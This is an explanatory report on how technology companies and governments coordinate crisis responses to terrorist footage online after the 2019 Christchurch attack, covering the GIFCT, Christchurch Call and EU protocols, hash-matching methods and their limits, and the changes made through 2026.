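# Crisis protocols for terrorist content: how technology companies and governments alert each other across borders, and what this offers for AI emergencies

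## What happened online after the Christchurch attack, and what was set up in response?

A crisis protocol for terrorist content is an agreed procedure by which technology companies and governments warn each other, within hours, that footage of an attack is spreading online. Three such protocols took shape in 2019, after an attacker killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March and broadcast part of the killing live on Facebook. One came from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in 2017 and now a non-profit run by its member companies. Another belongs to the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and companies, and the third was the European Union's. The protocols are meant to help rival companies and foreign governments share a warning before anyone has the full picture. Companies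 and governments would face the same difficulty in an AI emergency, meaning a fast-moving event, caused by an AI system or its misuse, that threatens serious harm in more than one country.

### 15 March 2019

The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack reconstructed the afternoon minute by minute. At 1.26 pm the attacker updated his Facebook page with links to seven file-sharing sites that held a written statement. Two minutes later he posted on 8chan, an anonymous discussion board, and pointed readers to the Facebook page. The commission concluded that he meant this post to recruit people to spread the video, and that it worked. At 1.32 he emailed 34 recipients, among them the prime minister's office and media organisations. At 1.33 he began livestreaming from a camera on his helmet. He opened fire at the first mosque at 1.40, and the first emergency call reached police a minute later.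 The stream stopped at 1.51, just before he arrived at the second mosque.

Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, gave the company's fullest account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). He said the video was viewed fewer than 200 times during the live broadcast and about 4,000 times in total before Facebook removed it. No user reported it during the broadcast. The first report came 29 minutes after the stream began, at about 2.02 pm by the commission's timeline, and Facebook did not prioritise it. The company's reviewers fast-tracked recently ended live videos only when a user reported them for suicide, and this user had chosen a different reason. Automatic detection also missed the video. Rosen explained that such systems learn from thousands of examples, that footage of this kind was rare, and that flagging everything similar could overwhelm reviewers with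 livestreamed video games.

Police alerted Facebook to the video, but it is unclear exactly when. A Facebook policy director told reporters that day, in remarks carried by the Whanganui Chronicle, that police had made contact shortly after the stream began. A chronology from the German broadcaster DW puts the removal at 1.57 pm, which is hard to reconcile with a user reporting the original video five minutes later. Bromell (2021) writes in *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* that the video was online for nearly an hour before police flagged it. Facebook said that it removed the video "within minutes" of hearing from police, but RNZ's *4000 people watched Facebook video before anyone reported it* (2019) noted that the company did not specify how many.

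Before Facebook received any alert, an 8chan user had posted a link to a screen recording of the video on a file-sharing site. Rosen believed the video spread more widely from there, because many later versions showed the same browser bookmarks bar as that recording. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, roughly four in five attempts, and removed about 300,000 more that had got through. These are Facebook's own counts of files, and the NZ Herald pointed out that nobody knows how many people saw the 300,000. Bromell also cites a later Facebook total of 4.5 million pieces of content by the end of September 2019, though that is a broader measure than videos in a single day.

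The video also spread on YouTube. Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, said in an interview carried by the radio station KETR (2019) that at some points uploads came at about one a second. YouTube removed tens of thousands of videos and deleted hundreds of accounts, according to The Daily Beast's *Youtube Says It's Removed 'Tens of Thousands' of Videos*. Its executives also temporarily disabled searches for the footage, a step they called unprecedented, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Blocked 1 Video Upload Per Second of New Zealand Mosque Shooting*. Copies appeared on Twitter, Reddit, LiveLeak and 4chan as well. Some people saw the killings only because the video played automatically in their feeds, the Royal Commission found, and survivors watched it from their hospital beds.

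The footage also hindered the emergency response. After his arrest, the attacker told officers that he was one of ten gunmen. Meanwhile, staff at police headquarters were watching the stream on a delay and had reason to think it was live. RNZ's *Police thought delayed footage was second attack on Al Noor mosque* reports that a commander later told the inquest that police at first took it for a second attack on the same mosque. The confusion contributed to a delay in getting patients to hospital, according to Newshub's *Christchurch mosque attacks* (2023). Knowing what the video was and when the events in it had happened would have helped emergency responders as well as moderation teams.

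### Why no company could stop it alone

Large platforms recognise known videos by their hashes. A hash is a short numerical fingerprint that software computes from an image, video or document. When a user uploads a file, the platform computes its hash and compares it with a stored list. If the hash is close enough to one on the list, the platform can block the upload or send it to a reviewer. Nobody can easily rebuild a file from its hash, so companies can exchange hashes without sharing the footage.

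The method depends on the copy resembling the original, and the Christchurch copies often did not. Rosen described a core group who kept re-uploading edited versions to defeat detection. Many more people defeated it by accident when they filmed a television with a phone, recorded their own screens or trimmed a clip before sending it to a friend. Websites seeking traffic re-cut the footage, and broadcasters showed parts of it. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants, each of which could account for many uploaded files. Its engineers resorted to matching the soundtrack when the picture had changed too much. Propaganda from groups such as ISIS had been easier to block, Rosen wrote, because mainstream media do not rebroadcast it and few ordinary users pass it on.

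Each company could also act only on its own service. Facebook could delete a post that linked to a file-sharing site, but the file stayed there for others to download and upload elsewhere. Facebook staff did check other social media sites to judge what might spread to their own, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the company's first detailed statement. New Zealand's internet providers blocked whole sites that hosted the video, on their own initiative and without any framework to guide them. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern applauded the decision but told the NZ Herald she could understand why the providers felt vulnerable making it.

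Sonderby reported that GIFCT's members had been in close contact since the attack, and that Facebook had shared more than 800 distinct videos through the forum's common database, along with web addresses and notes on how it was enforcing its rules. But the companies had no agreed routine and no established channel to governments. Ardern recalled officials in the Beehive, the government's offices in Wellington, trying to reach YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft and asking "What are we doing?" A later NZ Herald report said that the companies had neither joint protocols for tagging the content nor established people to contact. Ten days after the attack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was in Wellington for meetings. Paul Ash, head of the country's National Cyber Policy Office, said in the interview transcript published as Scoop's *The Nation* that Smith was instrumental in introducing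 officials to the key people at Facebook, Google, Twitter and Amazon.

Police did reach Facebook, but one agency contacting one company is far from a system. Ardern went further and said that better coordination "would have prevented the large scale proliferation" of the video. That cannot be tested, and Facebook's own figures are evidence against so strong a claim. The company had the original file, full control of its service and thousands of reviewers, and one copy in five still got through. A contact list can speed up the first removal and get hashes to other companies sooner, but it does not help software recognise a copy filmed from a television with a phone.

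### GIFCT and the Christchurch Call

GIFCT was nearly two years old at the time of the attack. Its founding statement of 26 June 2017, published by Microsoft (2017) and the other three companies, set out work on shared technology, research and the exchange of knowledge with smaller firms, governments and civil society. The forum built on a hash database that the companies already shared. Its initial tasks did not include responding to an attack in progress.

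Bromell explains that member companies had restricted the database to material connected with organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, because each company defines terrorism differently. The Christchurch attacker acted alone and belonged to no listed group, so the companies had to make an exception for him. By July 2020, footage from him made up 6.8% of the database.

Ardern enlisted President Emmanuel Macron of France, who was hosting a meeting of G7 digital ministers that May. New Zealand and French officials met executives from Microsoft, Facebook, Twitter, Google and Amazon in California on 1 and 2 May to work on a text. The NZ Herald reported that it went through six versions in ten days. On 15 May 2019, in Paris, 17 governments (New Zealand and France included), the European Commission and eight companies adopted the Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist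 content online.

The Christchurch Call is a three-page, non-binding agreement. Governments promise to enforce existing laws and address the causes of extremism. Companies promise to try to prevent uploads of terrorist content, act on the particular risks of livestreaming, offer users an appeal and publish regular figures. Governments and companies also jointly commit to developing ways to respond to content after an attack "rapidly, effectively and in a coordinated manner", which "may require the development of a shared crisis protocol". The later crisis arrangements grew out of this commitment. Every action under the Call must be consistent with human rights, including freedom of expression. McCulloch, in *Christchurch Call*, reports that the White House backed the overall goals but still declined to join, citing freedom of expression and of the press.

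On the same day, the five companies from the California meeting published their own nine-point plan. In the version posted by Facebook (2019), the companies commit to creating a crisis protocol, where the Call says only "may", and to having incident management teams coordinate action and distribute information. It was not yet settled who would run the protocol. InternetNZ's *Reporting back* records that at the Paris summit Ardern asked whether GIFCT could widen its role and host a crisis response function.

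### The decisions of September 2019

The companies responded through GIFCT, which in July made crisis response the fourth part of its mission and introduced joint procedures for its members (GIFCT, 2019). On 23 September, at the United Nations in New York, GIFCT (2019) announced that it would become an independent organisation with its own executive director and staff. An industry-led operating board would govern it, while governments and civil society would have only an advisory role, through a committee. The United States agreed to join that committee even though it had not signed the Call.

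Ardern and Macron announced the Call's own Crisis Response Protocol at the same meeting. Governments and companies use it to contact each other during an online crisis. In Scoop's *Remarks to Christchurch Call Leaders' Dialogue*, Ardern calls it a shared understanding of "who to contact and how to do it". The NZ Herald reported that it included a list of country and company contacts, and arrangements for sharing hashes, web addresses and keywords. Ardern compared it to civil defence, which prepares a country for fires and floods. Another 31 countries and two international organisations joined the Call that day.

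All these arrangements share two ideas. The first is activation, the formal decision that an event meets a protocol's criteria. Companies watch the news and talk to each other all the time, but activation starts the official alerts and sharing. Under GIFCT's Content Incident Protocol, for instance, activation meant adding hashes of the attacker's video to the common database for every member to check against (GIFCT, *Content Incident Protocol*).

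The other is the distinction between content made by attackers and footage from bystanders. The Content Incident Protocol covered only video made by the attacker or an accomplice. The Christchurch attacker had planned how his video would be distributed before he started shooting, so the broadcast was part of the attack. Footage from a witness's phone or a security camera may show the same deaths, but it was not made to advertise the violence, and journalists, investigators and families may need it. A working group convened by GIFCT (2023) later gave bystander footage a separate section in its handbook on responding to incidents.

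### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

The protocols have changed a lot since then. GIFCT (2025) describes the latest overhaul on the companies' side, and *Christchurch Call*, a page from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), records the change in the Call's status.

- June 2017: Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube found GIFCT.
- March 2019: An attacker livestreams the Christchurch shootings on Facebook.
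- May 2019: Governments and companies adopt the Christchurch Call in Paris.
- July 2019: GIFCT introduces the Content Incident Protocol (CIP), its alert for attacker-made video of killing or attempted killing.
- September 2019: New Zealand and France announce the Christchurch Call's Crisis Response Protocol (CRP), by which governments and companies reach each other in a crisis.
- September 2019: Companies and police at Europol, the EU's police agency, test the CIP alongside the EU Crisis Protocol, the EU's procedure for the same kind of event.
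- October 2019: GIFCT activates the CIP for the first time, after a shooting in Halle, Germany.
- June 2020: GIFCT names its first full-time executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen.
- May 2024: The Christchurch Call's move to non-governmental status becomes public.
- September 2025: GIFCT launches three activation types to replace the CIP and its other alert levels:
  - Perpetrator Content Incident (PCI), for content the attacker made.
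  - Digital Footprint Incident (DFI), for an attacker with a significant online presence who produced no media as part of the attack.
  - Incident Advisory (IA), for events that are unclear or have no obvious end.
- March 2026: The EU Online Crisis Response Framework, a voluntary mechanism for police and platforms, replaces the EU Crisis Protocol.

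## How does the companies' protocol work, from first alert to stand-down?

From 2019 to 2025, GIFCT reserved its highest alert, the Content Incident Protocol (CIP), for events that met four criteria. In September 2025, GIFCT replaced it with the Perpetrator Content Incident (PCI), which has a looser definition but follows the same steps.

### The four criteria

GIFCT activated the CIP only when all of these were true:

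1. A terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event had taken place in the real world.
2. The attacker or an accomplice had livestreamed or recorded video.
3. The video showed murder or attempted murder.
4. The video was spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that its arrival there seemed inevitable.

Requiring a real event rules out threats, hoaxes, fabricated videos of attacks that never happened, and propaganda with no attack behind it, however violent. But the phrase "mass violence" covers shootings with no known political motive. The link to terrorism can be hard to establish early on, according to a New Zealand government-led mapping of the various protocols, published with Saltman's *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs* (2022). If the companies had to wait for police to announce a motive, the video would have a long time to spread before they acted.

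The second criterion excludes bystander footage and written statements with no video. Because the video must show killing or an attempt at it, a clip of the attacker explaining himself or driving to the target does not qualify either. The number of victims does not matter, so a stabbing with one victim could qualify, but an attack that killed dozens would not if no attacker filmed it.

The last criterion excludes a video that stays in a private group or on an obscure site. It is also the only one that requires a forecast, because if companies are to act before the footage reaches them, somebody has to judge that it will.

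The Christchurch livestream would have met all four criteria from 1.40 pm, when the attacker opened fire, but no user reported the video to Facebook until 22 minutes later. A protocol like this one can speed up the response to a video only once someone has noticed it.

### From first message to debrief

The procedure begins with ordinary messages between GIFCT's staff and member companies about violence that might produce footage, sometimes before anyone knows whether the attacker filmed anything. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, these messages covered 113 incidents in 2025, and GIFCT made 14 activations of all types that year. The staff also supply context, such as translations of slogans and slurs in 2025. GIFCT (2025) reports that in 2024 it brought in outside experts and research tools to help members understand what they were seeing.

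If an event seems to meet the criteria, it goes to GIFCT's Operating Board, which consists of member companies. The PCI requires a formal decision by the board, as the CIP did before it, and the executive director takes part "as needed". Meta, Microsoft and YouTube made up the board in mid-2025, and Discord and Twitch won seats for 2026. The companies that decide therefore often have the video on their own services. Their moderators can quickly confirm what is spreading, but no government or outside expert has a vote.

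After the decision, GIFCT alerts all its members and tells the affected government that footage of the attack is circulating. Members can now add hashes of the attacker's content to the common database, under a label that names the attack. GIFCT keeps sending them updates, including public information about the event and the attacker.

From then on, each platform searches for the footage itself, reviews what it finds and applies its own terms of service. Two platforms may therefore treat the same clip differently, for example if only one of them allows short extracts in news reports.

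GIFCT ended a CIP when members could confirm that the volume of content, and its potential impact, had "noticeably decreased", but it set no numerical threshold. Ending the activation closes the official alert, though members can still add hashes as new versions turn up.

GIFCT then invites its members, governments and civil society groups to a debrief on what prompted the activation and what the companies did. In 2024 it also began sending members a bulletin after each activation, with information about the attacker's ideology and, where possible, leads for moderators and investigators.

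### How a fingerprint survives editing

The database accepts two kinds of hash, which Tom Thorley, then GIFCT's director of technology, describes in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023). A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, matches only the exact file, because changing even one pixel produces an entirely different number. These hashes are very fast to calculate and look up, and they almost never produce a false match, but people can evade them by re-saving the video in another format. A perceptual hash comes out nearly the same for two files that look nearly the same, so it catches more copies but also produces some false matches.

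Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, gives a simple worked example in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). The software turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes 1 or 0 for each square, depending on whether the square's average brightness is above or below the average for the whole picture. These 25 digits, in order, are the hash. Compressing the picture changes almost every pixel slightly, but it rarely moves a square's brightness across the overall average, so most of the digits stay the same.

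PDQ, one of the perceptual methods in GIFCT's database, is a more elaborate version of this idea. Facebook developed PDQ for still images and TMK+PDQF for video, and in August 2019 it made both free for anyone to use. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) says that the company shares hashes of this kind with smaller companies through GIFCT.

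PDQ averages small areas of the image and then describes the result as a combination of waves of light and dark, a technique called a discrete cosine transform. This yields a grid of 16 by 16 values. Each value above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0, which makes a hash of 256 bits. To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The distance is 0 for identical-looking images and should be about 128, or half the positions, for unrelated ones. PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of 30 or less as a match.

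That leaves a wide margin. If the 256 bits behaved like independent coin tosses, the distance between unrelated images would have a standard deviation of 8, and a distance of 30 would be more than 12 standard deviations below the average. But real images of the same kind tend to share a layout, so false matches are more likely than this calculation suggests.

Video matching also has to account for time. TMK+PDQF converts every video to 15 frames a second, describes each frame with a variant of PDQ and averages the descriptions over various periods. To compare two videos, the software first compares the plain averages of all their frame descriptions, which take up only a kilobyte each. If the similarity score reaches 0.7 (1 would be a perfect match), it compares a larger set of averages that reflects the order of events, and again requires a score of 0.7.

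Researchers from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University tested both methods soon after their release. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), they took 225,887 images and 3,366 videos from ten child abuse investigations, altered them in various ways and checked whether the software still recognised them at the recommended thresholds.

| Alteration | Still images (PDQ) | Videos (TMK+PDQF) |
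|---|---|---|
| New file format | 99.96% matched | All matched |
| Smaller picture | Nearly all matched at 256 pixels, many missed at 64 | All matched at half size |
| Added text | Most matched | Most matched |
| Opaque logo in the corner | Just over half missed | Typically below the threshold |
| Cropping | Missed after the loss of even a few per cent | Match improbable after the loss of 20% |
| Rotation | Sharp decline beyond about 5 degrees | Not tested |
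| Five-second title screen at the start | Not applicable | Most missed |
| Five seconds cut from the start | Not applicable | Nearly all matched |

The methods work well when a video has been changed only by accident as it passes from one service to another, such as by compression or resizing, but badly when what is in the frame changes. Filming a television with a phone crops the picture, tilts it and adds the edge of the set, which helps to explain why so many Christchurch copies got past Facebook. Oddly, cutting five seconds from the start of a video had little effect on matching, but adding a five-second title there defeated the software most of the time. Dalins and colleagues had expected a title to matter less in a longer video, but had too few long videos to tell.

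These tests are seven years old and used files from a different type of crime. A platform can catch more altered copies by setting a looser threshold than the recommended one, but it will then flag more innocent files. Dalins and colleagues found that catching cropped images meant doubling the PDQ threshold to about 60 and comparing extra hashes for each picture. GIFCT has since adopted newer methods, including a video algorithm called vPDQ that Meta released in 2022. But no perceptual hash is free of errors, and Ofcom warns that people can adjust an image to avoid a match, or adjust a harmless one to cause a match.

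Companies can deal with this by hashing each new version as it appears. When a moderator at one company finds a cropped copy that the software missed, the company can share a hash of it so that all the others can catch that copy and its near-duplicates. This is why companies keep adding hashes for many hours during an activation instead of relying on one hash of the original.

The common database still lacks the audio matching that Facebook resorted to after Christchurch. Thorley called audio a gap in 2023, and GIFCT's plans for 2026 list audio analysis as one subject for a new working group.

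### Who adds hashes, and what happens after a match

Only GIFCT and member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. Governments cannot add hashes. A company that finds terrorist content on its service hashes the file, checks that it fits GIFCT's inclusion criteria and submits the hash with labels that describe the content. The company does not share information about the user who posted it.

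In 2019, GIFCT widened the criteria to include attackers who belonged to no listed group. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos and propaganda in PDF form. It uses a text hash to compare the wording of these documents. GIFCT now also accepts web addresses that lead to such material.

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, but not all were connected to the database. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that were using it or preparing to, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord, Twitch and Dropbox. TikTok, Snap and Roblox, which joined GIFCT that year, are not on the list. During an activation, every member gets the alert, but members without a connection have to find the footage by other means.

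In the process that GIFCT describes, when an uploaded file matches a hash in the database, a human reviewer decides what to do under the platform's own rules. A match does not trigger removal automatically, partly because those rules differ between members and partly because a hash describes only what a file looks like. A news bulletin and a fan's tribute may contain the same frames and produce nearly the same hash, so a reviewer has to look at the caption, the account and the surrounding material to tell them apart.

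GIFCT does not dictate how members use the hashes, so each company decides whether to block matches immediately or have people review them for context first. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies of the video at upload, too many for any team of reviewers to check one by one.

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Each item is a group of files that look the same or nearly the same to a person, and has about six hashes on average. Members added roughly 123,500 hashes during 2025, yet the number of distinct items was about the same as a year earlier. This suggests that most additions were new versions of material already in the database, although the comparison is inexact because members also removed some hashes and GIFCT rounds its totals.

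Only about 13% of the hashes in the database had a label from an activation. Around 92% had a label for a type of behaviour (a hash can have both), and about three-quarters of those behaviour labels were for glorifying terrorist acts. The database grows mainly through everyday moderation, and during a crisis the companies use a system that their staff already know.

Members can check each other's work by marking whether they agree with a hash and its labels. By the end of 2025 they had done so for about 2% of hashes, and nearly all of that feedback was positive. This is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because the share is so small and members presumably choose which hashes to comment on. Checking also gets harder over time, because privacy law may require a company to delete the original file, after which nobody can compare the hash with it. Some companies then remove the hash too.

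GIFCT tells the public that nobody can reverse a hash to recreate the original. Thorley wrote more cautiously that there were indications that AI systems could reverse hashes made with some methods. If so, a list of hashes would need almost as much protection as the footage itself.

### From one level to three types

In 2019 the CIP was GIFCT's only level of response, so the companies had no formal response to an attack that mattered online but had no qualifying video. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* shows the first use of a lower level, called an Incident, on 6 July 2021, after a shooting in Amsterdam. The Incident Response Framework (IRF), GIFCT's name for the whole set of rules, soon had three tiers, with the CIP at the top and the Content Incident (CI) in the middle.

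Members could share hashes of the attacker's content under a CIP or a CI, but not under an Incident. GIFCT used the CI only twice, after attackers released videos of their violence in Udaipur, India, in 2022 and in Volgograd, Russia, in 2024. The CIP's criteria covered recorded video as well as livestreams, so it is unclear from them why GIFCT ranked those two events lower.

GIFCT's levels could also look to outsiders like a judgement on the attacks themselves, though they were meant to reflect the type of activity online and the response to it. GIFCT classed the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 as an Incident, its lowest level, while a livestreamed stabbing in Eskişehir, Türkiye, the following year reached the highest.

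In 2024 GIFCT and the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, a research centre, convened a working group to review the whole framework. The result was a report called *Future-Proofing GIFCT's Incident Response*. In a February 2025 summary, GIFCT (2025) attributes the review to concerns about a possible rise in AI-generated content around terrorist attacks and about growing violence by people who radicalise themselves or who follow accelerationist movements, which hope to hasten the collapse of society. The abstract of GIFCT's working group report on the CIP and the IRF repeats both concerns.

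The new framework took effect that September. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* calls its three types "non-hierarchical", so the choice between them depends on what the attacker did online and how clear the situation is. The PCI replaces both the CIP and the CI, and covers any content by the attacker that relates directly to the attack. The CIP required a video of killing, which is now just one example of the content covered.

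The Digital Footprint Incident (DFI) suits cases where an attacker radicalised himself. Investigators may have no organisation to look into, but the attacker may have left accounts on half a dozen services, and a company that finds one account can help the others find the rest.

The Incident Advisory (IA) suits events that may go on for days, such as a hostage-taking or a series of attacks. A procedure that ends when uploads decline is a poor fit for such events. GIFCT can change an IA to another type when more information arrives.

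| | Perpetrator Content Incident (PCI) | Digital Footprint Incident (DFI) | Incident Advisory (IA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Attacker-made content from the attack is online | The attacker was active online but made no media as part of the attack | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end |
| Information shared | Public information about the event and attacker, and updates among members | Information about the attacker's online presence and tactics, and support across platforms | Updates and support as the event unfolds |
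| Hashes of the attacker's content | Yes | None in 2025 | None in 2025, but possible if the event becomes a PCI |
| Afterwards | Bulletin to members, and a debrief with governments and civil society | Bulletin to members | Bulletin to members |

Two shootings on 10 September 2025 are an early example of how the types differ. A gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in Orem, Utah, and a student opened fire at a school in Evergreen, Colorado. GIFCT's activation list has Orem as an IA and Evergreen as a DFI. Under the old framework both would probably have been Incidents, a label that gave moderators no indication of what to look for.

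The redesign deals less clearly with AI-generated content, which none of the three definitions mentions even though it was one of the two stated concerns. A PCI could cover a synthetic video that the attacker made as part of his attack, but not a fake that a stranger made afterwards, because the attacker did not produce it. GIFCT could use an IA to warn members about such fakes, but an IA does not by itself allow their hashes into the database.

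### Kuching, October 2026

A recent PCI, which followed a violent extremist attack in Kuching, Malaysia, shows the steps in sequence. The times come from GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event* (2026) and are in US Eastern time, 12 hours behind Kuching.

- 21 October, before 8.46 am: GIFCT and its members are already exchanging information about the violence, in case it meets the criteria.
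- 8.46 am: GIFCT activates the PCI. It alerts all members, the Malaysian government and its own Independent Advisory Committee, and members can begin sharing hashes of the attacker's videos and images.
- 9.15 am: GIFCT publishes a notice of the activation.
- 22 October, 3.54 pm: GIFCT concludes the PCI.
- 4.45 pm: It publishes a summary of what it did.

The activation lasted 31 hours and 8 minutes. GIFCT says it ended the activation then because of the time since the violence had ended and what members reported about attempts to upload new versions. These reasons are close to the old CIP rule, and again there is no figure for how far the attempts had fallen.

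In that time members added about 826 visually distinct items to the database, or roughly 27 an hour. The Kuching total isn't directly comparable with the 800 or so distinct videos that Facebook shared after Christchurch, because it includes still images and comes from all the members that took part. It counts versions, so it doesn't measure how many copies people uploaded, how many the platforms removed or how many viewers saw one.

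The summary also does not show how quickly the companies acted at the start. It omits the times of the attack and the first upload, so outsiders cannot work out how long the footage circulated before 8.46. The only delay they can measure is the 29 minutes between the activation and the public notice. GIFCT said it would hold debriefs with its members and outside groups to look for improvements.

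## How do governments take part, and how do their protocols connect with the companies'?

GIFCT alerted the Malaysian government as soon as its board activated the protocol for Kuching, but governments have no vote in that decision. A government that wants to start a response itself has to do so outside GIFCT's protocol. The Christchurch Call's Crisis Response Protocol (CRP) serves governments in many parts of the world, the EU has a mechanism for its member states, and the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand have national protocols.

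Most of the public detail on how these protocols compare comes from a mapping that New Zealand officials led in 2022, one of a set of papers that Saltman introduced for GIFCT. The officials first asked governments about protocols that the rest of the field might have missed, and found none. They then sent a detailed questionnaire to the six known protocol owners: GIFCT, the Call, the European Commission and the three countries. Parts of their comparison are now out of date, because GIFCT has since replaced its alert levels, the EU has changed its protocol twice, and an independent foundation now coordinates the Call.

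### The Christchurch Call's protocol

Governments and companies that support the Call drew up the CRP together in 2019, with help from civil society groups. Ardern called it "operationally ready" at its launch that September, in a statement that Scoop published as *Progress made on eliminating terrorist content online*.

The contact list is the simplest part of the protocol and may be the most useful. If the CRP had existed on the day of the Christchurch attack, New Zealand officials and the companies would already have known whom to contact in each other's organisations.

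OpenGov Asia reported at the time that the protocol also sets common thresholds, and actions that follow once an event reaches them. According to the 2022 mapping, the content has to show or call for imminent serious harm to life and be linked to a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack. Because the attack only has to be suspected, officials don't have to prove a motive before they alert others. They do need some sign of extremism, whereas GIFCT's rules also cover "mass violence" of any kind.

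Officials then judge whether the event is a crisis. They consider how fast and how widely the content is spreading, or is likely to spread, and how many countries and companies it could affect. The CRP rates an event's seriousness with a grid called a risk matrix, which it borrows from the EU's protocol. A crisis protocol is needed only when ordinary procedures can't cope, so it isn't needed for a video that one company can find and remove by itself, however horrible the video is.

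When an event passes the test, governments and companies contact each other more often and share what they know. The CRP is voluntary and gives governments no new legal powers, so each company still decides what to remove under its own rules.

It is less clear who can start the procedure. Neither Ardern nor Macron specified this when they announced it. The New Zealand officials wrote in 2022 that the CRP was "the only mechanism available to most non-EU governments to initiate a collective response", which implies that any participating government can start one. It is unclear whether others have to agree first, or whether a company can start it too.

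The limits of the other protocols support the officials' claim. Companies decide when to activate GIFCT's protocol, the EU's protocol serves EU members, and each national protocol serves one country. Without the CRP, a government in Africa or Latin America would have to contact each platform separately, as New Zealand did in 2019.

The claim still appears to hold in 2026. The EU's procedure now includes a warning to affected countries outside the EU, and GIFCT informs the relevant governments when it activates a Perpetrator Content Incident (PCI). But a warning does not give those governments a way to begin their own response.

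The CRP also doesn't reach every government. The mapping's first recommendation on participation was for the Call and GIFCT to extend their contact arrangements to more governments, "subject to appropriate criteria and safeguards". The officials also wanted a discussion about countries with weaker laws and human rights protections, and about state-sponsored violence, which events in Afghanistan and Ukraine had made urgent. A government that can report a massacre video through these contacts could also use them to press companies to remove evidence of its own violence.

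### The EU's protocol and its successor

Police play a larger part in the EU's arrangements. These grew out of the EU Internet Forum, which the European Commission set up in 2015 to bring together governments, companies and Europol, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Internet Forum adopts “Crisis Protocol” to prevent viral spread*. EU home affairs ministers adopted the EU Crisis Protocol in October 2019, according to Counter Terror Business' *Tabletop exercise to disrupt terrorist content online*.

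A later factsheet, the European Commission's *The revised EU Crisis Protocol* (2023), divides the procedure into four steps:

1. **Detection:** Participants identify an incident as a crisis, after assessing its geographical reach and the chance that the content will go viral.
2. **Notification:** A company that sees a possible crisis alerts the affected member states, Europol or both. Warnings also go the other way, from member states and Europol to companies and to any affected country outside the EU.
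3. **Coordination:** Europol sets up a Crisis Coordination Team. Police send companies web addresses and hashtags to check, companies report what they have removed, and police keep a log of the crisis.
4. **Post-crisis report:** Everyone directly involved assesses the response together and looks for gaps.

In the third step, police mostly send referrals, a routine tool of Europol's Internet Referral Unit. An expert checks a post against the law and the company's terms of service, then sends the company the post's web address, an explanation and a request for review. A shared application stops two countries from reporting the same post and helps them avoid disrupting each other's investigations. The company makes the final decision, according to Europol's *2021 EU IRU Transparency Report* (2022). Authorities in the member states had sent more than 97,900 referrals by December 2025. The crisis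 procedure therefore relies on a system that its users know from everyday work, as with GIFCT's hash database.

When Europol consulted police specialists about the first version of the protocol in 2020, they pointed out that nobody had explained how to carry it out. Europol responded in March 2021, about a year and a half after ministers had adopted the protocol, with a playbook that specified each police body's role, responsibilities and channels of communication.

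By May 2023 the Commission had simplified the activation criteria and added principles for talking to the public. Under these principles, governments should reassure people that somebody is managing the crisis, give them facts, counter false rumours and keep terrorists from exploiting the attack. Companies cannot do this well because they have no authority to announce, for example, that an attack is over. New Zealand's officials had listed guidance on public communication as unfinished work a year earlier.

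On 4 March 2026 the forum's ministerial meeting endorsed the EU Online Crisis Response Framework to replace the Crisis Protocol. Like the protocol, the new framework is voluntary. The European Commission's *10th EU Internet Forum Ministerial Meeting* (2026) lists two changes: early warning alerts and more emphasis on protecting victims online.

The alerts are meant to get police and companies talking sooner. Under the old protocol, participants had to identify a crisis before the formal procedure began. A press release for the European Commission's counterterrorism agenda, *ProtectEU* (2026), describes the aim as cooperation "at an early stage before a crisis fully emerges". The agenda itself says member states should be able to use the framework whenever an incident leads to heightened online activity related to an attack. That is a much looser trigger than the viral spread of a video. GIFCT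 had decided on a similar change six months earlier, adding activation types for attacks without a video.

Earlier alerts will also mean more alerts that lead to no further action. Only about one in eight of the incidents that GIFCT's staff and members discussed in 2025 led to an activation. If Europol's warnings follow a similar pattern, companies will have to take them seriously even though most will lead to no further action. The Commission's announcement does not specify what would trigger an alert or who would send it, so it is hard to judge how heavy that burden will be.

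The emphasis on victims could change which footage the participants care about. GIFCT leaves out bystander footage, but a family that comes across a relative's death online suffers no matter who filmed it. In February the Commission promised police and companies guidance on bystander footage, with the stated aim of protecting victims' dignity.

The agenda contains three further plans:

- Europol will run a technical platform for coordination during a crisis.
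- Europol will build a European hash-sharing database for terrorist and violent extremist content, in which both member states and companies can flag and match files. This would give governments a direct part in work that companies have so far done among themselves.
- The Commission will tie the framework to the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, which has crisis provisions of its own.

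The last plan could make the framework less voluntary in practice, because a company may respond differently to a request from the authority that also enforces the law against it.

### The national protocols

The United Kingdom's protocol is the oldest and predates the Call. The government developed it in 2017 after several attacks with an online element, including the Manchester Arena bombing that May. It has the clearest rule on bystander footage of any protocol in the mapping, covering such footage if it exceeds a threshold and breaks the platform's terms of service. Officials often have to infer why someone filmed and shared a clip, because the protocol covers a post in support of the attacker but may not cover an eyewitness account.

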